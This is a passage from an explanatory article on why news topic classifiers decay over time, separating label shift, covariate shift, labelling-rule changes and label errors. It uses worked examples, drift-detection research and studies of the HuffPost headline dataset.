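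They probably do not. Sobhy also tested four models on 2,100 articles from outlets that were not in the training data, using the publishers' sections as labels. A classifier trained on French news recovered 52% of the Economy labels, and three language models recovered between 38% and 46%. In every other section, all four recovered at least 67%. Each language model therefore disagreed with more than half of the publishers' Economy labels, and the classifier often disagreed with the same ones.

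A person who saw only the text also had trouble with Economy, choosing it for 22 of 40 such articles, although they matched the publishers' labels for 82.6% of articles overall. The text often does not reveal whether an outlet will file a story about a budget under Economy or Politics. Giving the language models five or seven examples did not help. Stronger models may be better at identifying what an article is about, but that would not tell them which desk handled it.

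Asking several language models does not fully solve the problem either. *Conflict or Strategy?* (2026), a study of how French headlines portray two political parties, used models from three companies and warns that they are not statistically independent. As the study's main safeguard, people checked 400 headlines without seeing the models' answers.

Language models are more useful for choosing which labels people should check. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), experts reviewed labels that language models disagreed with in several text datasets, none of them about news topics. They concluded that at least 3% of the labels were wrong in one dataset and at least 15.8% in another. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) uses a language model to direct people to likely errors in two datasets for translating sentences into logic. About 42% of the items contained errors, and correcting them raised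 the measured accuracy of leading models by 11 to 23 percentage points.

Such a search can also miss most of the errors. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), model judges looked for wrong labels in collections of difficult photographs, and a person labelled the same images without seeing the judges' answers. In one collection, the judges found about 65% of the wrong labels, after a correction for the person's own oversights. In ImageNet-A, a set of images that earlier classifiers got wrong, they found 1 of 14. Language models may have similar difficulty with news about unfamiliar subjects, especially events that happened after their training. If a language model doesn't flag the label of such a story, that is little evidence that the label is right.

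## Can unlabelled articles tell the explanations apart?

In general, the text of new articles alone cannot show which of the four explanations is right, because different explanations can fit exactly the same texts but imply different topics for them. This is inconvenient because new articles are plentiful and easy to collect, while labelling them takes time.

### One number, three explanations

The two-topic classifier from the first explanation gives an exact example. In the old period, Politics and Entertainment were equally common, and the classifier recognised 90% of politics articles and 80% of entertainment articles. It was therefore right 85% of the time and predicted Politics for 55% of articles. In the new period, it predicts Politics for 69%. If this prediction is the only observable feature of an article, the unlabelled articles provide only that 69% figure.

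Under label shift, the classifier still predicts Politics for 90% of politics articles and 20% of entertainment articles. It can then predict Politics for 69% of all articles only if politics articles have grown to 70% of the total, as calculated with BBSE. Accuracy rises to 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 80% = 87%, because the topic the classifier recognises better has become more common.

Under covariate shift, the probability of each topic given the prediction stays the same instead. As in the EM example, the probability of Politics is 82% for articles predicted as Politics and 11% for those predicted as Entertainment. The new share of Politics is therefore 0.69 × 82% + 0.31 × 11%, or about 60%. Accuracy falls to 0.69 × 82% + 0.31 × 89%, or about 84%, because the classifier now predicts Politics more often, and its Politics predictions are less reliable than its Entertainment predictions.

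Under concept shift, neither set of rates has to hold. For example, editors might have moved so many campaign stories to Entertainment that Politics still makes up only half of all articles.

| Share of all articles | Old period | New period, label shift | New period, covariate shift | New period, one possible concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted Politics, truly Politics | 45% | 63% | 56.5% | 45% |
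| Predicted Politics, truly Entertainment | 10% | 6% | 12.5% | 24% |
| Predicted Entertainment, truly Politics | 5% | 7% | 3.4% | 5% |
| Predicted Entertainment, truly Entertainment | 40% | 24% | 27.6% | 26% |
| **All predicted Politics** | **55%** | **69%** | **69%** | **69%** |
| All truly Politics | 50% | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 87% | 84% | 71% |

Someone who has only the unlabelled articles sees only the row in bold. Collecting more articles would make the 69% more precise but would give no information about the other rows.

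Many other rule changes would fit the same data. The classifier would be right 69% of the time if editors now filed everything under Politics, and 31% of the time if they filed everything under Entertainment. Under concept shift, the share of Politics and the classifier's accuracy could each be anything from 0% to 100%.

A publisher who assumes label shift will conclude that the classifier has improved and will correct its probabilities towards Politics. If covariate shift has actually occurred, the classifier has become slightly worse but its probabilities were already right, so the correction makes them wrong. The publisher can find out whether the share is 70% or 60% only by getting labels for some of the new articles.

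### What the new texts can rule out

Unlabelled articles can still show that label shift is false. Under label shift, each topic reads as it did before, so the new articles must be a mixture of the old topics' texts. In the example, the classifier would then predict Politics for between 20% of the articles, if all are Entertainment, and 90%, if all are Politics. If it predicted Politics for 95%, BBSE would estimate the true share as (0.95 − 0.2)/0.7 = 107%, which is impossible. Sampling error can produce small violations of this kind, so it is reasonable to set a slightly negative weight to zero. But doing the same with a large violation would hide evidence that label shift is false.

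The observed 69% passes this test easily. The test becomes stricter with more features. In an earlier example, Politics stayed at 50%, but entertainment stories mentioned politicians so often that BBSE wrongly reported growth to 70%. Suppose one can also see whether an article names a celebrity, and that all the additional entertainment stories mistaken for Politics do so:

| | Old politics articles | Old entertainment articles | Mixture with 70% Politics | New articles |
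|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted Politics, no celebrity | 80% | 5% | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| Predicted Politics, names a celebrity | 10% | 15% | 11.5% | 26.5% |
| Predicted Entertainment | 10% | 80% | 31% | 31% |

The classifier predicts Politics for 69% of the new articles, as before, but 26.5% of all the new articles now both get that prediction and name a celebrity. That share is higher than in either old topic, so no mixture of the two old topics can produce it.

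Lipton and colleagues propose a version of this test for many features at once. It weights the old articles by the estimated topic weights, here 1.4 for Politics and 0.6 for Entertainment, and compares their average features with those of the new articles. If label shift is a good approximation, the averages should differ by no more than sampling error. For predicted politics stories that name a celebrity, the averages here would be 11.5% in the weighted old articles and 26.5% in the new ones.

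Passing the test does not establish label shift, because ruling out covariate shift requires labels. Covariate shift places no limit on which texts arrive, so it would have fitted the new articles just as well if they had matched the 70% mixture exactly. Even if the classifier predicted Politics for 95% of new articles, covariate shift would still be possible and would imply a true Politics share of 78%.

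A change in the labelling rule need not change the text. HuffPost's writers could have written the same headlines about Donald Trump the day before and the day after the July 2015 announcement. Recording the wrong labels doesn't change the text either.

Unlabelled articles are most informative when the distribution of their texts has not changed. An unchanged distribution rules out covariate shift by definition, and it rules out label shift if no two topic mixes would produce the same distribution. If the classifier then disagrees with the recorded labels more often than before, either the rule linking text to topic has changed or more labels are wrong. This reasoning is of limited use for news, where the distribution always changes to some degree.

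### Why more unlabelled data does not help

The example is one case of a general result. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows that, even with perfect knowledge of P(X, Y) and Q(X), one can work out the new accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if one's assumptions leave a single possible Q(Y|X). Assuming label shift or assuming covariate shift achieves this under suitable conditions. Knowing that one of the two holds, without knowing which, is not enough.

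To prove this, suppose that two versions of Q(Y|X) are both possible and that they differ for some headlines. Take a classifier that answers Entertainment wherever the first version makes Politics more likely than the second does, and Politics wherever the first makes it less likely. Its error rate is higher under the first version than under the second, although the available data are the same.

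Therefore, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. González and colleagues found a similar limit in their experiments on estimating class shares, where none of the six methods they tested worked well under all the shifts they created.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues illustrate their result with a single continuous feature whose values follow a different bell curve for each of two topics. The new data are an exact mixture of the same two curves in new proportions, so they pass the mixture test. But covariate shift also fits the data, and it generally gives a different error rate.

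The paper claims that the two error rates differ for every classifier, which is slightly too strong and results from a sign error in the derivation. For example, a classifier that recognised 85% of articles in each of two equally common topics would be 85% accurate in the new period under either assumption. If it predicted Politics for 69% of new articles, the true share would still be 77% under label shift but 63% under covariate shift. The general result stands, because it needs only one classifier for which the error rates differ.

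The paper also proposes a practical method, average thresholded confidence. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out old articles below it equals the classifier's error rate on those articles. The share of new articles below the same threshold estimates the new error rate. On a range of image and text datasets, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But the method must fail for some shifts, such as a change in the labelling rule. When HuffPost moved Trump's campaign to Entertainment, a classifier trained earlier would have stayed just as confident that the headlines belonged in Politics.

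An older set of theorems concerns training a classifier instead of measuring its accuracy. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, consider an algorithm that receives labelled old examples and unlabelled new ones, and must produce a classifier for the new period. They examine three assumptions that might make this possible:

- Covariate shift holds.
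- Some classifier of the type in use does well in both periods. In symbols, λ = min [error of h in P + error of h in Q] is small, where the minimum is over all classifiers h of that type.
- The texts of the two periods are similar. In symbols, d = 2 × max |P(h(X) ≠ h′(X)) − Q(h(X) ≠ h′(X))| is small, where the maximum is over all pairs of classifiers h and h′ of that type. So d is small if any two classifiers disagree with each other about equally often in both periods.

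One theorem shows that covariate shift and a small λ together do not guarantee an accurate classifier. For any ε > 0, there are old labelled data and new texts for which every algorithm can fail, however many examples it receives. For each algorithm, some labelling of the new texts satisfies covariate shift and λ ≤ ε, but the algorithm has at least a 50% chance of producing a classifier that is wrong on at least half of those texts. The other theorem proves the same for covariate shift and d ≤ ε. Both theorems cover only two-topic problems and place mild conditions on the type of classifier.

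By contrast, a 2006 paper had shown that a small λ and a small d are enough together, so also assuming covariate shift is redundant. Unlabelled articles can be used to estimate d. But λ depends on the labels of the new articles, so we can't check that it is small without those labels.

In the proofs, no text appears in both the old and the new period. One possible rule assigns every new text to Politics, and another assigns every new text to Entertainment. Both rules agree with all the old labels, and covariate shift holds under both because no text can change its label between periods. For any classifier the algorithm produces, the error rates under the two rules add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

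Headlines also rarely repeat word for word, but news classifiers still work because editors usually give similar headlines the same topic. The labelling rules in the proofs need not do this. The theorems show that successful adaptation depends on the assumption that editors label similar headlines alike. Unlabelled headlines cannot confirm this assumption, and HuffPost's 2015 decision broke it for stories about Trump. The theorems do not show that adaptation usually fails on news.

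Ben-David and colleagues also show how strongly the results of importance weighting can depend on this assumption. In a version of their example, old headlines are spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 100. Those from 70 to 90 belong in Entertainment, and the rest belong in Politics. The classifier can only choose one cutoff, assigning everything below it to Politics and everything above it to Entertainment. Without weights, its best cutoff is 70, which misclassifies only the top tenth of headlines.

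In the new period, all headlines score above 90. Importance weighting gives no weight to headlines with lower scores and moves the cutoff to 100, so the classifier now labels every new headline Politics. This reduces the error rate from 100% to 0% if editors have kept the old rule, but raises it from 0% to 100% if they now put such headlines in Entertainment. The old labelled headlines and the new unlabelled ones are identical in both cases.

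### What drift tests detect

Monitoring systems often use two-sample tests, which check whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same distribution. In the two-topic example, the test would compare the 55% of old articles predicted as Politics with the 69% of new ones. With 100 articles from each period, the difference is about two standard errors, which is only just significant. With 1,000 from each, it is more than six. But a significant result shows only that the predictions changed, which is true under all three explanations.

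*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of detecting shifts in several datasets. The best approach was to apply two-sample tests to the outputs of a pretrained classifier, which have far fewer dimensions than the raw data. Lipton and colleagues prove that when the conditions for BBSE hold, the predicted shares change if and only if the topic mix does. Without the label shift assumption, a change in the predicted shares proves only that the text changed somehow. The text can also change without affecting the predicted shares, for example if Olympic stories replace football stories and the classifier labels both Sports.

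Rabanser and colleagues also found that domain classifiers help to describe a shift and judge whether it is harmful. In news, the headlines that a domain classifier scores as most typical of the new period might show that stories about a virus have arrived, but not whether editors still file such stories under the same topics.

Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, reproduced part of *Failing Loudly* using the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their detection rates differed from the originals by 3 to 5 percentage points on average, depending on the test. When they removed some or all of the images in one class, the best of three tests, given 1,000 images at a time, detected the change in 60% of trials on MNIST and 27% on CIFAR-10. When they also altered the images, the rates were 100% and about 60%. A drift alarm may therefore be more likely to miss a change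 in topic mix alone than one accompanied by new kinds of story.

Pullu and colleagues also tested 20 artificial data streams in which P(X) stays fixed and only P(Y|X) changes. Tests that compared one feature at a time missed every change in four of the five families of streams. They detected changes in the fifth because of a flaw in the program that generated it. Four other tests detected the changes in every family by comparing all the columns jointly, but those columns included the true class.

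The paper calls these tests unsupervised and treats the model's own output as the label in a deployed system. The tests would then miss a pure rule change, because a fixed classifier gives the same outputs for the same texts. Tests can miss a change even with true labels. When Pullu and colleagues attached artificial labels to Trendyol's data and changed fewer than 0.6% of them, none of their tests reliably distinguished the affected data from the rest.

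Monitoring the reasons for a classifier's predictions has the same limit. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) compares how much each feature contributes to predictions on old and new data. This can reveal that a classifier has begun to rely on different words. But the contributions depend only on the classifier and the text, so they stay the same if only the labelling rule changes.

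News itself offers a clear example of what a domain classifier can detect. Zsolnai, Lörch and Arnold (2025), in *Neural Total Variation Distance Estimators for Changepoint Detection in News Data*, looked for turning points in 197,170 Guardian articles from 2000 to 2022. For each date, they trained a classifier to tell articles from the preceding 180 days from those of the following 180 days. Its error rate gives an estimate of the total variation distance between the two sets of texts:

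D = ½ Σₓ |p(x) − q(x)| = 1 − 2 × (lowest possible error rate)

The error rate here weights both sets equally. D is 0 if the two sets have the same distribution, because the best classifier can then only guess and its error rate is 50%, and D is 1 if no text could occur in both sets. In the two-topic example, D is 0.14, and someone who guesses the period from the predicted topic alone is wrong 43% of the time.

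Peaks in D coincided with the attacks of 11 September 2001, the COVID-19 pandemic and presidential elections. On average, the highest peak in each yearly dataset was 39 days from the nearest date on a list of major historical events, compared with 111 days for a randomly chosen date.

Zsolnai and colleagues also created artificial turning points by switching abruptly from one Guardian section to another, such as from UK News to US News. The method located each one to within about a day. Such a switch changes only the topic mix, whereas the pandemic also brought new kinds of story. Both produce a peak in the same score. Zsolnai and colleagues add that a change in the publisher's policy can also alter the data.

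If P(Y|X) stays fixed, accuracy cannot change by more than the total variation distance D, which limits how much covariate shift can explain. In the two-topic example, if a few labelled articles showed that accuracy had fallen from 85% to 65%, covariate shift alone could not be the cause, because the 20-point drop is larger than D, which is 14 points. This argument is harder to use with full texts because a domain classifier gives only a lower bound on D. A better classifier might find further differences, so a low score does not show that the text changed too little to explain the errors.

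### Does it matter whether the topic or the text came first?

Knowing how the labels came about might make it possible to tell the explanations apart, which cannot be done from the texts alone. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes between predicting an effect from its cause (causal learning) and predicting a cause from its effect (anticausal learning). The underlying idea is that the process that turns a cause into an effect does not depend on how common each cause is. According to *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022), we should therefore expect only the probability of the effect given the cause to stay fixed, and not the probability of the cause given the effect.

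When an annotator reads a finished article and chooses its topic, P(Y|X) describes how the annotator decides. That need not change just because different articles arrive, which supports assuming covariate shift. When a politics desk commissions a story, the topic comes before the text, and P(X|Y) describes how reporters write about politics. Label shift is supported here because reporters need not write differently just because the desk orders more stories.

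Whether the text or the topic comes first also affects what a classifier can learn from unlabelled articles. If the text comes first, the distribution of texts and the labelling rule are separate, so more texts give no information about the rule. If the topic comes first, the articles are a mixture of the texts typical of each topic, and unlabelled articles can help reveal those groups. Schölkopf and colleagues found support for this in three earlier studies of semi-supervised learning, which trains on labelled and unlabelled data together.

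*Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin et al., 2021) applies the distinction to language datasets. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), the paper classifies predicting a review's sentiment as anticausal, presumably because reviewers form an opinion before they write. Other tasks have no clear direction or use data of both kinds.

By this standard, the text comes first in MN-DS, whose creators labelled finished articles, and in RCV1, where a program and editors coded finished stories. Covariate shift is therefore the more natural starting assumption for both. Newsrooms probably mix the two orders, because desks commission some stories for their own sections, while editors choose a section for others, such as news agency stories, after reading them. The HuffPost dataset does not record whether the section or the text came first.

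One label for an article can come before its text and another after it. For example, the politics desk may commission a story for its own section, and a researcher may later read the finished story and label its subject.

Knowing the order shows which conditional probability describes a separate process, but that process can change too, so the order alone does not establish either kind of shift. Editors who read articles before filing them can adopt a new rule, as HuffPost's did in 2015, and reporters on a politics desk can start to write differently. Lipton and colleagues also point out that neither label shift nor covariate shift holds when a third factor affects both text and topic. An election is such a factor, because it changes both the amount and the content of politics news.

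Jin and colleagues recommend that dataset creators record the causal direction, or collect data from one direction only. A newsroom could do this by noting whether a desk commissioned each story before anyone wrote it. In the two-topic example, suppose that half the articles are commissioned and undergo label shift, while the other half are filed by editors after reading and undergo covariate shift. If the classifier started with the same error rates in both halves, and its Politics predictions rose from 55% to 69% in each, the true share of Politics would be 70% among the commissioned stories and 60% among the rest, or about 65% overall. The record would let the newsroom correct the classifier's probabilities for the commissioned stories and leave the others unchanged. The predictions alone would not show that the two halves needed different treatment.

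## What the news corpora show

The public news datasets include labels from every year, so a researcher can measure directly how much accuracy an old classifier loses on later articles. Dividing the loss among the four explanations is harder, because the labels themselves have changed over time. Misra compared HuffPost's categories in 2013 and 2017 and found that the emphasis had moved from wellness, parenting and beauty to politics, world news and entertainment. Misra attributed this to what was happening in the world. If that is right, the HuffPost data contain a large, real change in topic mix.

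### Years without politics

The yearly counts in *The Algebra of Narratives and the Monitoring of Their Relative Dominance* make this reading doubtful. They cover a sample of headlines from four large categories, and they give these shares, with 2018 ending in May:

| Year | Headlines in the sample | Politics | Entertainment | Travel | Parenting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 9,100 | 0% | 9% | 46% | 45% |
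| 2013 | 9,650 | 0% | 12% | 39% | 49% |
| 2014 | 9,611 | 38% | 25% | 22% | 15% |
| 2015 | 9,670 | 55% | 37% | 7% | 0% |
| 2016 | 9,674 | 71% | 26% | 3% | 0% |
| 2017 | 9,645 | 75% | 23% | 2% | 0% |
| 2018 | 3,885 | 63% | 35% | 2% | 0% |

The zeros are exact, meaning the sample has no such headlines. The paper's sample has the same number of headlines for every week and keeps the proportions between categories. As a result, it contains more Parenting and Travel headlines than the full dataset. But this sampling is unlikely to remove a category with more than a few headlines, so the zeros must come from the data.

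HuffPost covered the 2012 presidential race between Barack Obama and Mitt Romney. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi et al., 2022) prints one of its headlines, about a broken app that cost Romney votes, with the label Tech. The years with no Politics articles in the dataset therefore reflect either gaps in the archive that Misra used or articles filed under other categories, not a lack of political news. Travel also fell from 46% of the sample in 2012 to 2% in 2017, although people had not stopped travelling.

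None of the 2012 and 2013 headlines in this sample are labelled Politics, so a classifier trained only on them could never predict that topic. Politics makes up 71% of the 2016 sample, so the classifier could label at most 29% of that sample correctly. BBSE and EM could not correct this, because they estimate shares only for topics that occur in the training data.

Some of the missing categories probably continued under another name. The dataset contains both Wellness (17,945 headlines) and Healthy Living (6,694), and both Parenting and Parents. Monthly counts from the raw data would test this. If Parents begins in the month when Parenting stops, the simplest explanation is that the category was renamed, and merging the two would restore a continuous series. If both run for years at the same time, they are different sections. In 2014, Parenting dwindled and Politics first appeared, which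 suggests a reorganisation of the site or its archive more than two unrelated changes in the news.

A renaming can also leave no trace in the data. Yao and colleagues list Queer Voices among the categories with headlines in every year from 2012 to 2018, but HuffPost reportedly called that section Gay Voices until 2016. If so, the archive had replaced the old name on earlier articles by the time Misra collected them, and an article's recorded label is not always the one it was published under. A similar later clean-up could also have moved Donald Trump's 2015 campaign stories from Entertainment back to Politics, which would remove the best-known change in labeling rule from the data.

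Part of the growth in Politics may still be real. Its share of the sample rose from 55% in 2015 to 71% in 2016, during a presidential campaign, and to 75% in 2017, when a new administration took office. Even if that growth was real, the change was not pure label shift, because the content of political news changed too. The paper scored headlines by how closely they matched short descriptions of recurring themes. During 2017, when Republicans tried to repeal the Affordable Care Act, a theme about pressure on the welfare state rose while the others mostly did not. A slightly larger Politics section would have raised all of its themes together, so a rise mostly limited to one theme points to a change in P(X|Y).

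### Nine points lost after 2015

In the best-known measurement of decay on HuffPost, Yao and colleagues kept only the 11 categories that occur in every year from 2012 to 2018: Black Voices, Business, Comedy, Crime, Entertainment, Impact, Queer Voices, Science, Sports, Tech and Travel. That left 63,907 headlines, less than a third of the dataset. They trained DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, on 35,558 headlines from 2012 to 2015. It correctly classified 79.40% of held-out headlines from the same years, but only 70.42% of those from 2016 to 2018.

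This nine-point gap is not typical of how much accuracy news classifiers lose over time. Yao and colleagues included only datasets on which accuracy dropped substantially. For each dataset, they tried several dates for splitting the training years from the test years and chose the one that gave the largest gap.

The loss was also uneven over time. Accuracy was highest in 2016, the first test year, and fell to 68.71% in the worst year. Given the three-year average, accuracy in 2016 cannot have been much above 74%, so more than half of the loss had occurred by then. One likely reason is that the held-out headlines from 2012 to 2015 often belong to the same running stories as the training headlines. A classifier trained on ten headlines about a murder trial, all labelled Crime, will easily classify the eleventh, but most trials of 2016 are absent from its training data. If so, much of the gap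 comes from changed text. But an editorial change around the end of 2015 would also produce a sudden drop, and a search for the largest gap would tend to put the split at such a change.

In another experiment, Yao and colleagues trained DistilBERT on headlines from all years, and its accuracy on the 2016 to 2018 headlines rose to 78.11%. The later headlines are therefore almost as easy as the earlier ones for a classifier trained on labels from the same period. By this measure, DistilBERT lost about 7.7 of the nine points because its training data stopped in 2015, and about 1.3 because the later headlines were harder.

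A classifier trained on new labels learns the new topic mix, the new names in the news and any new filing policy all at once, so any of the first three explanations could account for the 7.7 points. The fourth is easier to limit. A classifier cannot learn random labelling mistakes, so if they had become much more common after 2015, accuracy would have stayed low even with training labels from every year. Random mistakes therefore probably explain little more than the remaining 1.3 points. This limit does not cover systematic mistakes, which a classifier can learn like any other rule. It is also approximate, because the test set consists of all the headlines from 2016 to 2018, and if some of them were also in the training data for this experiment, the 78.11% is too high.

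None of the robustness methods came close to closing the gap. The best result in the main comparison was 71.18%, from mixup, which trains on blends of two examples and their labels. In a separate comparison, invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features that predict the label equally well in every period, reached 71.69%. Both improvements are about as large as the variation between training runs. All of these methods trained only on the old headlines, so none used unlabelled new headlines to estimate the new topic mix, a simple correction that often helped in RLSbench when class shares changed a lot.

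### What the choice of categories hides

Keeping only the 11 permanent categories prevents topics from appearing or disappearing between training and testing, but it does not hold the topic mix fixed. Travel is one of the 11, and Yao and colleagues' charts show the mix changing over the years.

The filter does not create a shift where there was none. For the topics that remain, P(X|Y) is the same as before, so if label shift holds in the full dataset, it also holds in the filtered one. The probability of a topic given the text becomes

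P(y|x, kept) = P(y|x) / Σₖ P(k|x)

where the sum runs over the kept topics k. If P(Y|X) stays fixed in the full dataset, so does this ratio, and covariate shift survives the filter too.

Filtering out categories can hide or disguise a change in the labelling rule. If editors move stories between two dropped categories, such as Wellness and Healthy Living, the change disappears from the data. If they move stories between a dropped category and a kept one, the change looks different because stories enter or leave the filtered data. This applies to HuffPost's policy, from July to December 2015, of filing Trump's campaign under Entertainment, which the filter keeps, instead of Politics, which it drops.

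Suppose that 100 headlines a month mention Trump, 90 about the campaign and 10 about comedians' jokes, which HuffPost files under Comedy. Before and after the policy, the 90 are in Politics, so the filter deletes them, leaving only the 10 in Comedy. During the policy, the 90 are in Entertainment, so the filter keeps them. A classifier trained on the years up to 2015 would have seen mostly Entertainment labels on Trump headlines. If it had only Trump's name to go on, it would misclassify every Trump headline that remained in 2016. The benchmark would count these errors as confusions between Entertainment and Comedy, and no one could tell from the score that they came from a policy HuffPost had reversed.

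The available figures do not show whether this happened on any scale. In the four-category sample, Entertainment's share rose from 25% in 2014 to 37% in 2015 and fell back to 26% in 2016, as one would expect if the section had temporarily carried campaign stories. But the share was also 35% in the first months of 2018, when there was no such policy. The ratio of Entertainment to Politics headlines was about two to three in both 2014 and 2015, so Entertainment did not grow relative to Politics in the year of the policy. Yao and colleagues report accuracy by year but not by category. A weekly count of headlines containing "Trump" in each section, from June 2015 to January 2016, would be a much better test, and the dataset has the dates and labels it needs.

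### Larger models and newer methods

Later studies have mostly looked for training methods that anticipate change. In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) tested whether a series of past models can be used to predict the next one. On HuffPost, they trained DistilBERT one year at a time, starting each year from the previous year's model, and tested each version on the following three years. The latest model had an average accuracy of 70.59%, compared with 68.84% for averaging the parameters of all the past models and 66.27% for extrapolating their most recent change. Across six tasks, including news summarisation and sorting academic papers, no method consistently beat the latest model.

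The extrapolation method that failed assumes that a model's parameters will keep moving in the direction they last moved. Even when Madaan and colleagues used future data to find the best step in that direction for news summarisation, the best step was often very small or backwards. This is plausible because news themes such as elections and Olympic Games come and go.

Their comparison also hints that few of the old labels were outdated. A model trained on all the headlines up to a given year scored 69.37%, about 1.2 points less than the latest model. If editors had changed their rule for many headlines, the old labels should have lowered the score much more. Even this small gap could equally come from the latest model's more current topic mix or vocabulary.

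In 2026, a study with larger models found even less benefit from yearly updating. Cai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, used the same 11 categories and the same split as Yao and colleagues. They compared ordinary training with yearly updating and with two methods that try to anticipate the future. One is their own, which lets only a small set of parameters change over time and extrapolates those. The other comes from Liu, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging*. It makes a specialised copy of a model for each past year and averages the copies, giving more weight to those that a forecast puts closest to the future. These are the error rates on headlines from 2016 to 2018:

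| Model | Ordinary training | Yearly updating | Averaged yearly copies | Extrapolated small core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | 29.2% | 29.1% | 30.1% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3 (0.6 billion) | 30.7% | 31.8% | 29.7% | 27.9% |
| LLaMA-3 (8 billion) | 19.3% | 19.5% | 19.3% | 19.0% |

Yearly updating had no real effect on DistilBERT and made the other two models slightly worse. Liu and colleagues had reported that their averaging raised accuracy on later years from 71.50% to 72.12%, but in this comparison it made DistilBERT worse. The extrapolated core did best with every model, though the gain with LLaMA-3 was only 0.3 points.

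The choice of model mattered far more than the training method. With ordinary training, LLaMA-3's error rate was about ten points lower than DistilBERT's, a difference larger than the whole gap Yao and colleagues measured. LLaMA-3's accuracy on future headlines (80.7%) was higher than DistilBERT's on headlines from its own period (79.40%).

The comparison between LLaMA-3 and DistilBERT is the best evidence from HuffPost against blaming a change in the labelling rule for most of the errors. Neither model's training on the task included labels from after 2015, but on at least a tenth of the later headlines, LLaMA-3 chose the recorded category and DistilBERT did not. For those headlines, the old labels and a better interpretation of the text were enough to predict the editors' choices, so it is hard to argue that the editors had changed their rule, and most likely DistilBERT was wrong.

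LLaMA-3 had an advantage that a classifier in 2015 could not have had, because some of its general training text came from after 2018. That text probably covered the events in the test headlines, and it may even have included HuffPost's pages with their section names. But Qwen3 is a newer model, also trained on recent text, and the small version tested here did no better than DistilBERT. Recent training text is evidently not enough without a model large enough to use it. Cai, Song and colleagues also report no accuracy on the old period, so LLaMA-3's accuracy may fall as much over time as DistilBERT's, only from a higher starting level.

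*Robust Satisficing Ensemble* combined eight ready-made language models and used the headlines from 2012 to 2015 only to set each model's weight. The combination classified 78.8% of the headlines from 2016 to 2018 correctly, and 77.2% in the worst year. The best single model scored 78.2%. These scores are not comparable with the earlier ones, because the paper used nine categories and over 84,000 headlines.

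The paper's method weights the models so that losses grow as slowly as possible when the topic mix moves away from the old one. On HuffPost, this gained 0.7 points over weights chosen for the old mix. Label shift may have caused more than 0.7 points of error, because reweighting the models can limit the damage from a new mix but does not apply the Bayes correction for label shift.

### Decay in other tasks

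News headline classifiers lose more accuracy over time than some classifiers and less than others. In Yao and colleagues' tests, the accuracy of a classifier that told male from female students in school portraits fell from 97.99% to 79.50% on portraits from later decades, twice the drop on HuffPost headlines. Accuracy fell by 7.8 points for sorting arXiv papers into 172 categories by title, and by 4.0 points for recognising land use in satellite images.

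How much a classifier's performance drops over time depends on how its categories are defined as well as on the texts. The drop tends to be smaller with broad categories, which may partly explain the smaller losses on arXiv papers in *Drift Happens*. Yao and colleagues note that papers about attacks on neural networks used to belong mainly to computer security and later appeared more often under machine learning. A classifier with separate categories for the two fields has to be updated to reflect this change, while one with a single category for computer science does not. A classifier for HuffPost's many overlapping sections is exposed to the same problem.

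Recent labels also help more in some fields than in others. In Madaan and colleagues' tests, the model trained on the latest data beat the one trained on all past data by 4.5 points on arXiv titles but was half a point worse on satellite images.

Huang and Paul (2018), in *Examining Temporality in Document Classification*, compared intervals that recur, such as winters, with ones that do not, such as particular years. Classifier performance varied over time, and a standard domain adaptation method improved it. The distinction is useful for news because a classifier that does badly in July may need articles from the previous July more than articles from June.

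Luu and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One!*, studied eight tasks using social media, scientific papers, news and reviews, and found stronger effects than earlier work had reported. They also found that further pretraining on unlabelled text from the new period helped a little, while training on labelled examples from that period helped much more. Unlabelled text can teach a model new names and phrases, so the further pretraining would probably have helped more if these were the only problem. But the result does not prove that labelling rules had changed, because labelled examples also show which topics the new names belong to.

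### Dividing the loss

None of the HuffPost studies measures how much of the loss each explanation accounts for. Cai, Song and colleagues state that the inputs, the label shares and the relationship between inputs and labels may all change over time, but they report only the total error, as do Yao, Madaan, Liu and their colleagues. Yao and colleagues' experiment with training data from all years comes closest, since it separates the effect of outdated training data from the difficulty of the later headlines.

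The studies by Esuli and colleagues on Reuters stories and by Zsolnai and colleagues on the Guardian each isolate one factor, but neither shows how much that factor reduced a topic classifier's accuracy in any real period.

The existing labels would allow at least one division. Let r_P(y) be the share of old headlines in topic y that the classifier recognises, and r_Q(y) the same share for new headlines. The change in accuracy is then

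Σ_y [q(y) − p(y)] × r_P(y) + Σ_y q(y) × [r_Q(y) − r_P(y)]

The first sum is the part due to the topic mix, and the second is the part due to changes within topics. Under label shift the second sum is zero, because the classifier recognises each topic as well as before.

Suppose there are only two topics. In the old period, 40% of headlines are about travel and 60% are about comedy. The classifier labels 90% of the travel headlines and 70% of the comedy headlines correctly, so its accuracy is 78%. In the new period, travel falls to 10% of headlines and the two rates fall to 85% and 65%, so accuracy is 67%. The first sum is −0.3 × 90% + 0.3 × 70% = −6 points, and the second is 0.1 × (−5%) + 0.9 × (−5%) = −5 points. Travel, the easier topic, became rarer, and this change in the mix accounts for 6 of the 11 points lost.

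Something like this may have happened on HuffPost, where Travel shrank sharply and is presumably easier to recognise than Impact or Comedy. Anyone who reruns the benchmark could calculate both sums from its existing category labels. The second sum is harder to separate by cause, because a new kind of comedy story, a new policy on what counts as comedy and a careless editor all reduce the share of Comedy headlines that the classifier recognises. The dataset records only each headline's final section.

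## What a small set of fresh labels can settle

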